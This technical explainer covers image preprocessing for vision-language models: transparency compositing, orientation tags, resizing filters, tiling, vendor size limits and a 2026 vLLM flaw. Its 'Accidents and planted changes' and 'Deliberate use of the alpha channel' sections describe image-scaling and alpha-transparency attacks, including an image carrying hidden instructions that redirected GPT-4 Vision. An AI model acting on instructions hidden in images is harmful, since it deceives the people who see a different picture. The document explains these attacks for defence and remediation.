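# How image preprocessing changes what vision-language models see: transparency, compression, resolution and input standardisation

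## What happens to an image before the model sees it

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to read receipts, describe photographs, operate software from screenshots and answer questions about charts. These models work on a processed version of the image rather than the file itself. A chain of ordinary software, called the image pipeline, decodes the file, reduces it to three colour values per pixel, usually resizes it, and cuts it into small regions that the model can process alongside words.

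Preprocessing usually does no harm. But every step depends on a choice made in advance, such as a background colour or a target size, and a choice that suits most images can spoil a particular one. A preprocessing artefact is a change in the model's input caused by the pipeline rather than the image's content. For example, a black label that disappears because software placed it on a black background is an artefact, but a label that a designer printed too small to read is not.

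Suppose someone exports a bar chart as a PNG, 1,200 pixels wide and 800 high, with black axis labels and a transparent background. On a white page, the labels appear as black text on white. The person uploads the chart and asks a vision-language model which bar is tallest.

### From file to pixels

The app handles the chart first. Its developer decides whether it passes the file on unchanged or shrinks the chart and saves it in a more compact format, such as JPEG, to speed up the upload. JPEG cannot store transparency, so an app that converts the chart to JPEG also gives it a background. Anthropic's *Vision*, the developer guide to image input for the Claude models, warns that lossy compression, which makes a file smaller by permanently discarding detail, can hurt a model's performance, especially when repeated. It advises developers to look at the images they actually send.

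The serving software, which receives requests and runs the model, decodes the compressed file into a grid of pixels. Decoding a PNG recovers the original pixels exactly, because the format's compression is reversible. The chart becomes 960,000 pixels with four numbers each, one each for red, green, blue and alpha, which records how opaque the pixel is. The file may also carry side information, such as a suggested background colour or the orientation of a photograph. W3C's *Portable Network Graphics (PNG) Specification (Third Edition)*, the standard for the format, lets decoders ignore all of it. If the file is an animation, Claude receives only the first frame.

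Image models generally expect three numbers per pixel, so the software must then remove the alpha values. A PNG file defines the picture and its transparency but not what lies behind it, so the background has to come from elsewhere. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, uses white by default and lets the operator set black or any other colour, according to its manual, *Multimodal Inputs*. The chart looks as the person saw it on white, but on black its black labels merge into the background and leave no trace in the pixels. vLLM's source code applies simple rules: it leaves three-colour images alone, flattens images with an alpha channel onto the configured colour, and sends everything else to a general conversion routine.

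### The model's own processor

How an image is prepared depends on the model. An open model normally comes with a processor, software that turns raw inputs into the kind of numbers used to train the model. A VLM needs one for text and one for images. Hugging Face's *Processors*, part of the documentation for the most common library for open models, gives PaliGemma as an example. PaliGemma combines the image processor of one existing model with the tokenizer (the program that splits text into units) of another.

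The image processor converts an image to RGB if necessary, then resizes, crops, rescales, normalises and pads it, using whichever of these steps the model requires. The model's developers choose the settings and store them in a small configuration file. According to Hugging Face's *Image processors*, the aim is to make incoming images match those the model was trained on. Preprocessing therefore differs from augmentation, in which trainers deliberately vary the brightness or rotation of images to make new examples. The caller can choose which of the library's two backends does the image arithmetic. By default, the library uses torchvision if it is installed and PIL if not. The documentation recommends PIL to anyone who needs the exact numbers of an older model's original implementation, which implies that the two backends can give different results.

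Resizing computes a new pixel grid from the original one. The processor's settings fix the new size for open models, while the provider's server sets it for commercial models, within limits that vary by model. The sender may have some control too. OpenAI, for example, offers developers a "detail" setting that controls how its servers prepare the image. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, pads every image to a square and resizes it to 336 × 336 pixels. This shrinks the chart by a factor of about 3.6, so letters 14 pixels high end up just under 4 pixels high.

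### Two meanings of "normalisation"

The resized grid still holds values from 0 to 255. The processor now shifts them into the range the model is used to. *VLM-guided Grounding Expert for Generalised Referring Expression Comprehension* (2026) gives a common recipe, applied there to the object detector Grounding DINO. It divides each value *x* by 255, subtracts a mean *μ* and divides by a standard deviation *σ*:

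x′ = (x / 255 − μ) / σ

For red, green and blue, the mean *μ* is 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406, and the standard deviation *σ* is 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. Normalisation turns a white pixel into (2.25, 2.43, 2.64) and a black one into (−2.12, −2.04, −1.80). The model's developers set these constants.

Engineers call this operation normalisation, which Hugging Face's *Image Processor* defines as subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. It discards essentially nothing, since anyone who knows the constants can reverse it. It also repairs nothing, since the chart on white and the chart on black go through the same arithmetic and stay as different as they were.

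Input standardisation means putting every image through one fixed, documented sequence of conversions before the model receives it, with set rules for transparency, orientation, size and format. People also call this normalisation, though it is separate from the arithmetic on pixel values described above. GitLab's *GHSA-8jr5-v98p-w75m* (2026), a security advisory about vLLM, uses "Not Normalized" in its title to describe photo rotation and one form of PNG transparency. It means that vLLM lacked a rule for turning photographs upright and for flattening certain transparent files. The formula above can be applied correctly to an image that is still sideways.

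### Patches, tiles and visual tokens

Finally, the software cuts the image into patches, small squares of equal size. The vision encoder, the part of the model that handles images, turns the patches into vectors (lists of numbers). Another component converts these into visual tokens, which have the form the language model uses for words and each represent a small region of the image. The model's designers decide how many tokens there are. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes two examples. LLaVA-1.5-13B divides a 336 × 336 pixel image into a 24 × 24 grid of patches and passes on 576 tokens. InternVL3.5-14B divides a larger image, 448 × 448 pixels, into a 32 × 32 grid, but merges each block of four into one and passes on 256 tokens.

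A large, detailed page loses much of its detail when shrunk into one small square, so many models first cut large images into tiles. A tile is a sub-image that the encoder processes separately, and it contains many patches. InternVL2.5-26B, as configured in *Beyond 'One Language, One Script'* (2026), uses 1 to 12 tiles of 448 × 448 pixels and adds a thumbnail of the whole image when there is more than one tile.

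Applying the published rules to the 1,200 × 800 chart gives the following.

| Model | Image after resizing and padding | Division | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 336 × 336 | 24 × 24 patches | 576 |
| InternVL3.5-14B, without tiling | 448 × 448 | 32 × 32 patches, merged in fours | 256 |
| GPT-4o, high detail | 1,152 × 768 | 3 × 2 tiles | 1,105 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default detail | 1,200 × 800 | 38 × 25 patches | 950 |
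| Claude | 1,204 × 812 | 43 × 29 patches | 1,247 |

The rows are not strictly comparable as measures of detail, because the GPT-4o figure is a billing count (85 tokens plus 170 for each tile) and the GPT-6 Astra figure leaves out a price multiplier of 1.2. They do show that different systems prepare the same image differently. A single system can also prepare several versions of an image. The image-editing model in *CrossPair* (2026) prepares one for each of three components: at an area of about 384² pixels for the VLM, about 1,024² for the branch that encodes the picture for editing, and exactly 224 × 224 for another vision model.

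### Why neither side notices

The user sees the original image at full resolution, the right way up, and on whatever background their image viewer supplies. The model receives only the processed version and has no original to compare it with. Anthropic and OpenAI both state that their models do not process a file's metadata, so a note there about transparency or orientation does not reach the model. The model's answer also looks no different from one based on an intact image. For example, a model that receives a chart without labels can still name a tallest bar.

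Error messages are rare too, because nothing in the software has failed. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, the company's servers resize oversized images, pad the right and bottom edges, convert formats and correct orientation after an upload. By default, they shrink a scanned A4 page of 1,075 × 1,520 pixels to 924 × 1,307 for the standard models without warning. Developers can ask the server to reject such an image, which turns what the guide calls "silent drift" into a visible error. This option covers only size, so the server still converts formats and corrects orientation.

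Research on these models has the same gap. Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified Interface Aliases* that annotators decide the right answer from the full-resolution image, while the model receives a preprocessed tensor (an array of numbers). If the model then gets the answer wrong, an outside observer can't tell whether a detail never reached the model or reached it but went unused.

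### Loss, mismatch and unfamiliarity

Information loss means that the pipeline has removed something no later step can recover. Cakiroglu and colleagues proved that resizing can completely erase the difference between two images. The resizing libraries they studied use whole-number weights, so certain patterns of pixel changes cancel out exactly. For example, when bicubic resampling, a common method, halves an image, adding 1, −3, 3 and −1, or any multiple of these, to four suitably placed neighbouring pixels in a row leaves the output unchanged. The team used such patterns to draw marks on pictures. In one pair, built on a mathematics problem, one image shows three marks and the other two, but after halving they are identical bit for bit. All 45 pairs they built for three models became identical in this way, while none of 147 control attempts did. Looking again or reasoning for longer cannot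 help a model tell such a pair apart, because it needs a different view of the original, such as a higher-resolution crop.

Cakiroglu and colleagues did not measure how often this causes everyday errors. With bicubic resampling, their construction worked only when the image shrank by a whole-number factor, and natural images rarely have the right size for that. They also show that if two tensors differ at all, some procedure could in principle tell them apart, so blur that makes a label harder to read does not prove that the information is gone.

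A mismatch is a difference between what the person sees and what the model receives, whether or not anything has been lost. For example, a phone may store a photograph sideways with a tag that viewing software uses to rotate it. A pipeline that ignores the tag gives the model every pixel, but the image is sideways. A mismatch can also add content. NIST's *CVE-2026-12491* (2026), the public record of the vLLM flaw, describes transparency information as "implicitly discarded or remapped" on conversion to RGB. According to GitLab's advisory, this could make faint overlays plainly visible to the model.

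Unfamiliarity may cause a model to misread an image even when it has the same picture as the person, in full detail, because its training included few images of that kind. OpenAI lists rotated or upside-down text and panoramic and fisheye images among the inputs its models handle badly, but it does not give the reason. Scarce training examples are a plausible but unestablished explanation. A processor with the wrong normalisation constants is a clearer example, because the whole picture can be recovered from the numbers, but they lie in a range the model never trained on.

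The categories overlap. The chart on a black background is both a mismatch and a loss, and changing the background to white would make a difference, but sending it at a higher resolution would not. Some failures fit none of the categories neatly. In *Reading Right, Answering Wrong*, Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026) changed an image's height by one pixel, which made MiniCPM-V-4.5 cut it into two tiles instead of four and changed the answer from right to wrong. The model could still read the correct number from the same visual tokens once the researchers told it where to look. Across 300 errors caused by such switches, models could still read the needed text in 59.3 per cent of cases. Loss cannot explain those cases. Unfamiliarity might, but the experiments point more directly to the model making less use of the relevant region.

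### Accidents and planted changes

The examples so far involve no malicious intent, but an attacker can exploit the same steps. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker arranges the pixels so that a picture looks innocent at full size but shows something else once the pipeline has shrunk it. Cakiroglu and colleagues adapted these attacks, which date from 2019, to make marks disappear rather than appear. GitLab's advisory compares the transparency flaw to AlphaDog, a known attack on how systems handle the alpha channel.

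Accidental artefacts and planted perturbations (small changes that someone makes to influence the model's answer) go through the same preprocessing, because there is no other route to the model. Resizing multiplies and adds pixel values without any information about who set them or why, so the two may be indistinguishable in the model's input.

Accidental and deliberate failures differ in frequency and severity. An accidental failure requires a file that happens to have the wrong property, such as dark labels and a transparent background. An attacker looks for that property and can choose an image size at which the cancelling patterns exist. This requires some knowledge of the pipeline's settings, but keeping them secret offers limited protection, because Cakiroglu and colleagues cite work from 2026 that recovered them by sending queries to the model. Low error rates on ordinary images are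 therefore weak evidence of safety against deliberate attacks.

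## Transparency, rotation and other file information lost on conversion

Besides the colour of each pixel, an image file may record how opaque each pixel is, which way up a photograph goes, and the later frames of an animation. An image viewer uses this information when it displays the file. A pipeline that converts the file to three colour values per pixel has to use it before or during the conversion, because the converted image cannot store it.

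### Compositing in numbers

Compositing merges a partly transparent image with a background colour to produce an opaque image. Yi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, a study of transparent video, give the formula that viewing software applies to each pixel. In the usual letters it is:

C = αF + (1 − α)B

F is the foreground colour in the file, B is the background colour, and C is the colour shown on the screen. The opacity α runs from 0 (fully transparent) to 1 (solid). Software calculates C separately for red, green and blue. Files commonly store α as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the software first divides it by 255.

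Some pipelines skip the formula, discard α and keep F unchanged, which treats every pixel as opaque. The table gives examples in shades of grey, where 0 is black and 255 is white.

| Pixel | F | α | On white | On black | α discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Transparent area, black stored beneath | 0 | 0 | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Transparent area, white stored beneath | 255 | 0 | 255 | 0 | 255 |
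| Black watermark at 10% opacity | 0 | 0.1 | 230 | 0 | 0 |
| Smoothed edge of a black letter | 0 | 0.5 | 128 | 0 | 0 |
| White logo | 255 | 1 | 255 | 255 | 255 |

A black label has a pixel value of 0 in every column, and only the area around it changes. The label differs from a white background by the full 255 levels but has the same value as a black background.

On a white background, the formula gives the watermark a value of 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 255 = 229.5, which rounds to 230, a pale grey that a reader hardly notices. If the software discards α, the watermark becomes solid black and hides any dark text it crosses. The effect on letters is milder. Drawing programs smooth their curves with partly transparent pixels, which also turn solid, so the letters get thicker and more jagged.

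White is a sensible default background because most documents have dark text, but no single colour suits every file. A white logo, for example, disappears against white.

*Seeing Red, Thinking Bad* (2026) tested how well VLMs read text as its contrast with the background varied. Accuracy went from low to high over a fairly narrow range of contrast, and where that range fell depended on the model and the font size. Dark grey labels on a black background might therefore be legible to one model but not to another. At low contrast, several models relied more on whatever text stood out, including decoys that the researchers had placed in the image, and so gave wrong answers.

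### Colours stored under transparent pixels

Where α is 0, the formula reduces to C = B, so F has no effect on what a person sees. The file still stores a value for F, which may be black, white or left over from an erased picture, depending on the program that wrote the file. Two charts can therefore look identical in a viewer but different after a pipeline discards α, as the second and third rows of the table show.

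In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Transparent backgrounds are now available in preview for GPT-Image-2 in the API*, one user reported finding a grey border under the transparent area of PNG files made by OpenAI's image generator, with more imagery beyond it. Software that discards α will make this hidden material visible. The same user found that the supposedly solid parts had opacity values of 252 to 254 out of 255. This matters much less, since black at 253 comes out as 2 instead of 0 on a white background.

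Another forum user tested what the generator itself receives. In *Understanding how gpt-image models on edits see "mask" and transparency*, the user made the back of a car transparent, with white as the stored colour of those pixels, and asked gpt-image-2 to mark and label any transparent areas. The model treated the back of the car as plain white. The user concluded that the model receives the stored colours but no information about transparency.

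This explanation may be right, but the test can't confirm it because white is also the most common background colour. A server that correctly composited the image onto white would have produced the same input. A stored colour such as magenta would have distinguished between the two explanations. In a later edit, the model painted the transparent part black, and the user acknowledged that some ambiguity remained. The test also used an image generator, and OpenAI may prepare images differently for the models that answer in text.

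An app can damage the image before it reaches any server. In *PNG transparency gets lost when uploading images in chat*, a thread on the support forum of the AI code editor Cursor, a user reported that the program seemed to convert uploaded PNG files to JPEG. A second user found that most of their PNG files appeared solid black. Either black stored under the transparent pixels or a black background would explain this, but it is unclear from the thread which was the cause. A reply suggested referring to the file by name instead of dragging it into the chat, which avoids the conversion, and the second user confirmed that something similar worked.

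These are individual reports. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often ordinary transparent charts, logos or diagrams mislead a VLM.

### The vLLM flaw of June 2026

vLLM had a rule for compositing and still mishandled some transparent files. The flaw, CVE-2026-12491, became public on 10 June 2026. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3406* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, explains the cause.

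A PNG file can record transparency in an alpha channel, which stores an opacity value for every pixel, or in a tRNS chunk, a short block of data that makes particular colours transparent. In a greyscale or RGB image, the tRNS chunk marks a single colour as fully transparent. In a palette image, where each pixel is a number that refers to a list of up to 256 colours, it can give each colour in the list its own opacity. Programs that shrink PNGs often use palettes for logos and simple charts because palette files are smaller.

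Pillow, the Python library with which vLLM opens images, sorts these files into modes. vLLM's older code composited only one of them.

| Mode in Pillow | Contents | What the older code did |
|---|---|---|
| RGBA | Three colours and alpha | Composited onto the chosen background |
| P with tRNS | Palette with transparent entries | Turned those entries into solid colours, often black or white |
| L with tRNS | Greyscale with one transparent shade | Made that shade solid |
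| LA | Greyscale and alpha | Discarded alpha |
| RGB with tRNS | Three colours, one of them transparent | Made that colour solid |

Setting the background to white had an effect only for the first row, so an operator could wrongly assume that it had solved the problem. A chart with black labels might come out correctly as an RGBA file but entirely black after an image optimiser had turned it into a palette file, although the two files look the same in a viewer.

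The advisory covers two other problems. vLLM did not apply the orientation tag that cameras add to photos, although Pillow has a function to do this. vLLM's code included a resizing function with an option to rotate, but according to the advisory, nothing outside the test directory seemed to call it. For animated PNG and GIF files, Pillow loaded only the first frame. If an animated chart starts with empty axes and then draws its bars, the model receives only the empty axes. OpenAI's developer guide, *Images and vision*, lists GIFs as supported only if they are not animated.

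The flaw affects versions 0.11.0 to 0.23.0. It also affects several Red Hat products, including Red Hat AI Inference Server and OpenShift AI, according to MITRE's CVE record. Its severity score is 4.8 out of 10, or medium. An attacker could exploit it over a network without an account, but the attack is difficult, exposes no confidential data and does limited damage to the integrity of results. On 17 June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation. The score rates the danger from attackers and doesn't measure how many ordinary users got a wrong answer about a logo.

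The developers have since merged a fix, and the record lists version 0.24.0 as unaffected. vLLM's current code checks for transparency in RGBA, LA and palette-with-alpha images, and in any file with a tRNS chunk. The default background is still white. The code also turns photos upright according to their orientation tag, but if this step fails, it ignores the error and passes on the photo unchanged. On 19 July 2026, GitLab still listed the flaw as having no solution available, although its page linked to the fix.

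### Orientation tags

When a phone or camera stores a portrait photo sideways, it normally adds an EXIF orientation tag, a number from 1 to 8 that gives the rotation or mirroring needed for display. A value of 1 means the photo is already upright.

Rotating a sideways photo would restore it exactly, but the conversion to plain colour values drops the orientation tag, so later steps lack the information needed to turn it the right way. Software therefore has to apply the tag before the conversion.

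The problem extends beyond vLLM. In *Which Way Is Up?*, Shi and Gong (2026) checked the official image loaders of five models that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from photos and found that four ignored the orientation tag. In one archive of a public photo collection, 40 of the 155 photos that display as portraits depend on the tag, so a loader that ignores it would deliver those 40 sideways.

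These models are not VLMs, and their task, working out where each camera stood, is unusually sensitive to rotation. When the researchers turned three photos in each set of twelve sideways, accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 fell by 0.03 for the most robust model and by 0.36 for the least. The sizes of these losses do not apply to VLMs. It does seem relevant, though, that confidence was a poor indicator of rotation in the two models that lost the most accuracy. It was lower on a rotated photo than on an upright one in only 70 and 62 per cent of comparisons, where chance would give 50.

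VLM software has had the same fault. The image loader in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on one's own computer, ignores EXIF data, so rotated phone photos reached the model sideways, according to a change titled *UI/jpeg exif orientation*. With this change, the program's web interface turns JPEG photos upright before sending them. A test checks that no orientation tag remains, since another program might otherwise rotate the photo a second time. The change affects only the web interface, so developers who send photos to llama.cpp by another route should rotate them first.

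*Data Extraction Accuracy Issues from Documents due to Image Orientation and OCR*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes recurring errors when a user extracted data from rotated or skewed document images with gemini-2.5-flash. The errors disappeared once the user straightened the images by hand. The user blamed a separate text-recognition step, but the same errors could arise if the model itself read sideways text badly. It is also unclear from the post whether the files had orientation tags or someone had scanned the pages sideways.

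Orientation tags can be missing or wrong. ETH3D, a photo set used to test reconstruction models, contains 34 sideways photos. The copies used in benchmarks have no tag, and the tags in the camera's original files mark all 34 as upright. In rare cases, a tag turns a photo sideways that was stored upright, as with one of the 812 photos in the collection mentioned above.

In such cases software has to judge the orientation from the picture. Shi and Gong tested two programs that classify a photo's orientation. They corrected 95 to 100 per cent of the rotated photos but wrongly turned 3 to 5 per cent of the upright ones. A classifier like this may spoil more photos than it repairs when few are rotated. If 1 in 100 is rotated, it would correct about 10 in every 1,000 photos and wrongly turn 30 to 50. A third program, which estimates the direction of gravity, left all 407 upright photos alone and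 corrected 97 per cent of the sideways ones, but only 15 per cent of the upside-down ones. None of the three was tested on documents, where estimating the direction of gravity is little help.

Asking the VLM for an image's orientation is not a reliable alternative. The commercial models tested in *RotBench* (2025) recognised upright images almost perfectly, but even strong models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably identify how an image had been rotated.

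### Deliberate use of the alpha channel

The clearest evidence that VLMs ignored transparency comes from attacks designed to exploit this. A transparent image file stores both colours and opacity values (α). An image viewer combines them, but a pipeline that discards α passes only the colours to the model. An attacker who controls both can therefore make a file in which a person sees one picture and the model receives another.

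McKee and Noever reported in *Transparency Attacks* (January 2024) that the attack worked on sixteen systems, including GPT-4 Vision, the image generator Midjourney and the object detector YOLOv5. In one example, people saw an airliner at a gate, but GPT-4 Vision described a mushroom cloud. The model described the airliner correctly when the picture had no alpha channel, so the error was not due to the picture's subject.

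In a follow-up the next month, *Exploiting Alpha Transparency in Language and Vision-Based AI Systems*, Noever and McKee (2024) tested examples closer to everyday work. They gave GPT-4 Vision a stock chart that rises in a normal viewer, and the model described a falling price. In another test, people saw a portrait of Thomas Edison, but the model followed written instructions hidden in the image to tell a joke about a Tesla car. Google's Gemini also described the hidden picture in a test image, although Google's earlier Bard models had been harder to fool. Both papers rely mainly on examples like these, so they show that the fault was widespread but don't give a reliable rate.

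The larger study, *AlphaDog* (Xia and Chen, 2025), tested 6,500 images on 100 systems, 80 open and 20 commercial. Most of the systems removed the alpha channel. In a separate experiment, all 20 participants identified the attack images as the innocent pictures. The abstract reports a 100 per cent success rate for the attack, and the same rate for a detector based on how pixel brightness is distributed.

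The first of those figures needs some care because the researchers' slides list Bard and Google's Cloud Vision service as exceptions that add a black or white background instead of dropping alpha. According to the slides, success with different file formats also depended on the model. UTSA's *Exposing AI Oversights*, an article from the researchers' university, nevertheless includes a video in which Bard mistakes a city skyline for a dog catching a frisbee. Even when a model adds a background, the person may see a different image because their viewer may use a different background.

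The method works only on greyscale images or grey regions of colour images, because a single opacity value acts on red, green and blue together and gives little control over hue. UTSA points out that X-rays and parts of road signs are grey, and shows ChatGPT describing a healthy hand as dislocated. McKee and Noever also found that the two pictures had to be roughly alike in tone, which often meant adjusting them by hand. The disguise also depended on the background behind the image, so images prepared for a light theme could reveal the hidden picture in a dark one.

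The fault lies in the conversion that precedes the model, and vLLM corrected its own version with a few lines of code. Noever and McKee therefore seem too pessimistic in believing that a remedy would require retraining the models and changing their architecture. However, compositing onto a fixed background cannot reproduce what every person sees, because video players use different backgrounds. Yi and colleagues found black in VLC and QuickTime, grey in YouTube's player, and white in the iPhone's Photos app, which uses grey for its thumbnails.

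### What current systems do

vLLM is the best-documented system. From version 0.24.0, it composites all common kinds of transparent PNG and applies the orientation tag. Anthropic states that its servers correct orientation. OpenAI's guide describes file types, size limits and resizing in detail, but does not specify a background colour for transparent images or mention orientation tags. The evidence for Google is mixed. Bard and Cloud Vision added a background in Xia and Chen's tests, but Yi and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash ignored alpha in video.

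The published test results for Google's and OpenAI's VLMs date from 2025 or earlier and may no longer hold. Xia and Chen have been working with Google, Amazon and Microsoft on the problem, and a provider can change its servers at any time without renaming the model. A sender can avoid the uncertainty by turning photos upright and placing transparent charts on a suitable background before uploading them.

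## Resizing: resampling filters, size limits and shifted coordinates

After converting the image to three colour values per pixel, software usually resizes it by resampling, or computing new pixels from the old ones. If a scanned page shrinks to a third of its width and height, each new pixel replaces nine old ones, and software can compute its value in several ways. How much the page shrinks depends on the model's size limits. Resizing also affects any position the model gives, because the coordinates refer to the resized image.

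### How resampling works

Each pixel of the new image corresponds to a point in the original. Nearest-neighbour resampling copies the original pixel closest to that point. Bilinear resampling averages the closest two-by-two block of pixels, giving nearer ones more weight. Bicubic resampling uses a four-by-four block, with weights taken from a cubic curve. Some of these weights are negative, which keeps edges sharp but can leave faint halos beside them.

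All three work well for enlarging an image. In a large reduction, however, the points lie far apart in the original, and the pixels between them may have no effect on the result. Smoothing the image before shrinking it, which is called anti-aliasing, prevents this. In practice, the software widens the filter in proportion to the reduction, so that every original pixel contributes.

When a row of alternating black and white pixels (0, 255, 0, 255 and so on) is shrunk to half its length, nearest-neighbour resampling keeps every second pixel, so the new row is solid black or solid white, depending on which pixel it starts from. Averaging each pair gives 127.5, a mid-grey. Both methods lose the stripes, but averaging preserves the overall brightness.

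No filter could have preserved the stripes. According to the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, a row of samples can represent a repeating pattern only if it has more than two samples per repeat. The stripes repeat every two pixels, so halving leaves one pixel per repeat. More generally, shrinking an image by a factor *s* loses any pattern that repeats every 2*s* original pixels or fewer.

Without smoothing, a pattern that is too fine for the smaller image can turn into a different one, which is called aliasing. If the same row shrinks by a factor of 2.1 instead of 2, nearest-neighbour resampling produces alternating bands of ten black and ten white pixels, which are not in the original. Fine hatching in a chart and the printed dots of a newspaper photograph can cause similar bands.

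Thin lines matter more for reading text. Suppose a white page has a vertical black line one pixel wide, such as a gridline or the stem of a small letter, and the page shrinks to a quarter of its width. Each group of four pixels across then becomes one pixel. The table shows the new pixel's value for each position of the line within the group, assuming that nearest-neighbour resampling picks the third pixel.

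| Position of the line | Nearest neighbour | Bilinear, no smoothing | Bilinear, with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 255 | 255 | 215 |
| Second pixel | 255 | 128 | 199 |
| Third pixel | 0 | 128 | 199 |
| Fourth pixel | 255 | 255 | 215 |

Without smoothing, the line may be black, grey or missing, and moving it by one pixel can change which. With smoothing, it always appears, and the rest of its darkness goes into the neighbouring new pixel. Smoothing also reduces contrast, turning the black line pale grey on white, and low contrast can itself make text unreadable to a VLM.

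### Why libraries disagree

Two programs can both use "bilinear" resizing and return different pixels from the same image. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, an August 2025 study by the security company Trail of Bits, reports that Pillow, PyTorch, OpenCV and TensorFlow implement the same filters differently. Their differences include smoothing and how they align the old and new pixel grids.

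The last two columns of the table both use bilinear resampling, so the difference between them shows how much smoothing matters. Alignment can matter as much. If a library lines up the centres of the pixels, each new pixel in the halved row of stripes falls midway between a black and a white one, and bilinear resampling gives grey. If it instead places the first new pixel on the first old one, every new pixel falls on a black one and the row comes out black.

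Bicubic resampling can also vary, because its formula has a free parameter, commonly set to −0.5 or −0.75. For a point midway between pixels, −0.5 gives the four nearest pixels in a row weights of −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16, while −0.75 gives −3/32, 19/32, 19/32 and −3/32. In the middle of a light stripe two pixels wide, with a value of 200 on a background of 100, the result is about 213 with −0.5 and 219 with −0.75, a difference a person would hardly notice.

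*On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2022) showed that Pillow widened its filters when shrinking an image, but commonly used functions in other libraries kept them at a fixed width, which caused aliasing. Researchers were comparing image generators by their Fréchet Inception Distance, a score computed by running resized images through another neural network. The aliasing changed these scores, so part of an apparent difference between two generators could come from the resizing code.

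A VLM could have a similar problem if its developers trained it with one library and an operator runs it with another. For ordinary screenshots, the choice of filter may hardly matter. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) reports that in internal tests of click accuracy, Pillow's Lanczos filter (a relative of bicubic that uses more pixels), the Mac tool sips and other common methods gave identical results. The guide doesn't list the other methods or publish the scores, and clicking a button is less demanding than reading a thin decimal point. Still, the tests suggest that a developer whose model clicks inaccurately should check the image size before the filter.

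### Published size limits

Anthropic and OpenAI publish their resizing rules, so a developer can work out in advance how large an image will be when it reaches the model.

Anthropic counts one visual token for each patch of 28 × 28 pixels, so an image *w* pixels wide and *h* high uses ⌈*w*/28⌉ × ⌈*h*/28⌉ tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. Claude 4.7 and later models accept up to 4,784 tokens and 2,576 pixels on the longer side, while all other Claude models accept up to 1,568 tokens and 1,568 pixels. The server shrinks an image that exceeds either limit to the largest size that satisfies both, without changing its proportions.

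The token limit determines the final size of most images. The limit on the longer side determines it only for elongated ones, such as panoramas. The standard tier reduces screenshots of 1,920 × 1,080 and 3,840 × 2,160 pixels to the same size, 1,456 × 819. The high-resolution tier keeps the smaller screenshot at its original size and reduces the larger one to 2,576 × 1,449.

An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch, a common setting for office scanners, measures 2,480 × 3,508 pixels. For the standard tier, the function that Anthropic publishes for developers returns a size of 924 × 1,307, which uses 33 × 47 = 1,551 tokens. Making the resized image one pixel taller would also widen it to 925 pixels, which would require a 34th column of patches and raise the total to 1,598 tokens, over the limit. For the high-resolution tier, the function returns 1,623 × 2,296, which uses 4,756 tokens.

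A point is 1/72 of an inch, so 10-point type is 10/72 × 300 = 41.7 pixels high in the scan, measured from the top of a tall letter to the bottom of a descending one. A lowercase "x" is roughly half as high. The standard tier shrinks the page by a factor of 2.68, which reduces the type to 15.5 pixels and the "x" to 7 or 8. The high-resolution tier shrinks it by a factor of 1.53, which leaves the type 27.3 pixels high. A 6-point footnote is 9.3 pixels high on the standard tier and 16.4 on the high-resolution tier.

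A sharper scan would not change these sizes. The same page scanned at 130 dots per inch also comes out at 924 × 1,307 on the standard tier, so the server discards nearly all the extra resolution of the 300-dot scan. Cutting the page into upper and lower halves before sending it does help, because each half shrinks to 1,307 × 924 and the 10-point type is 22 pixels high. Anthropic suggests cropping as one way to keep text legible, but advises against cutting away important context just to enlarge the text.

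OpenAI's rules vary more between models. Most of its current models use patches of 32 × 32 pixels, and the "detail" setting determines how far an image shrinks. By default, GPT-6 Astra keeps the original size unless a side exceeds 65,535 pixels. OpenAI rejects an image that still needs more than 30,000 patches. The A4 scan needs 78 × 110 = 8,580 patches, so it stays at full size. The older GPT-4o first fits an image into a square of 2,048 × 2,048 pixels, then reduces the shorter side to 768 pixels if it is longer.

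Applied to the A4 scan, the rules give these sizes:

| Model and setting | Size of the page | Height of 10-point type |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, standard tier | 924 × 1,307 | 15.5 pixels |
| Claude, high-resolution tier | 1,623 × 2,296 | 27.3 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 2,480 × 3,508 | 41.7 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | about 1,334 × 1,888 | 22.4 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, "low" | 362 × 512 | 6.1 pixels |
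| GPT-4o, "high" | 768 × 1,086 | 12.9 pixels |

The setting names can be misleading. On GPT-6 Astra, "high" gives fewer than a third of the pixels that the default does. On GPT-5.4, "low" allows this page 1,448 × 2,048 pixels, more than "high" does. The default is equivalent to "high" on GPT-5.4 but to "original" on GPT-5.5, so switching models can change the image size even when the program and the scan stay the same.

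Servers may reject very large images instead of shrinking them. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6,000 × 6,000 pixel image sent to GPT-5.6. The server rejects it at original detail, where it needs 35,344 patches, but accepts it at high detail, where it shrinks to 2,500 patches. Claude's servers reject images with a side above 8,000 pixels. They apply a stricter limit to requests with more than 20 images, for which Anthropic recommends at most 3,000 pixels a side. A request with 21 of these A4 scans could therefore fail, even though each page would be accepted alone.

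A developer can use the published rules to check for letters that are too small before running any tests. Larger letters may still be misread, because accuracy also depends on how the model divides the image and what it was trained on.

### Coordinates in the resized image

People also ask VLMs where things are. A program that fills in forms may need the corners of a box, and an agent that operates a computer needs the point to click. Claude answers in pixels, measured from the top-left corner of the resized image, so a program has to convert these positions before using them on the original image.

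If the original is *W* × *H* pixels and the resized image is *w* × *h*, the conversion is:

X = x × W / w  and  Y = y × H / h

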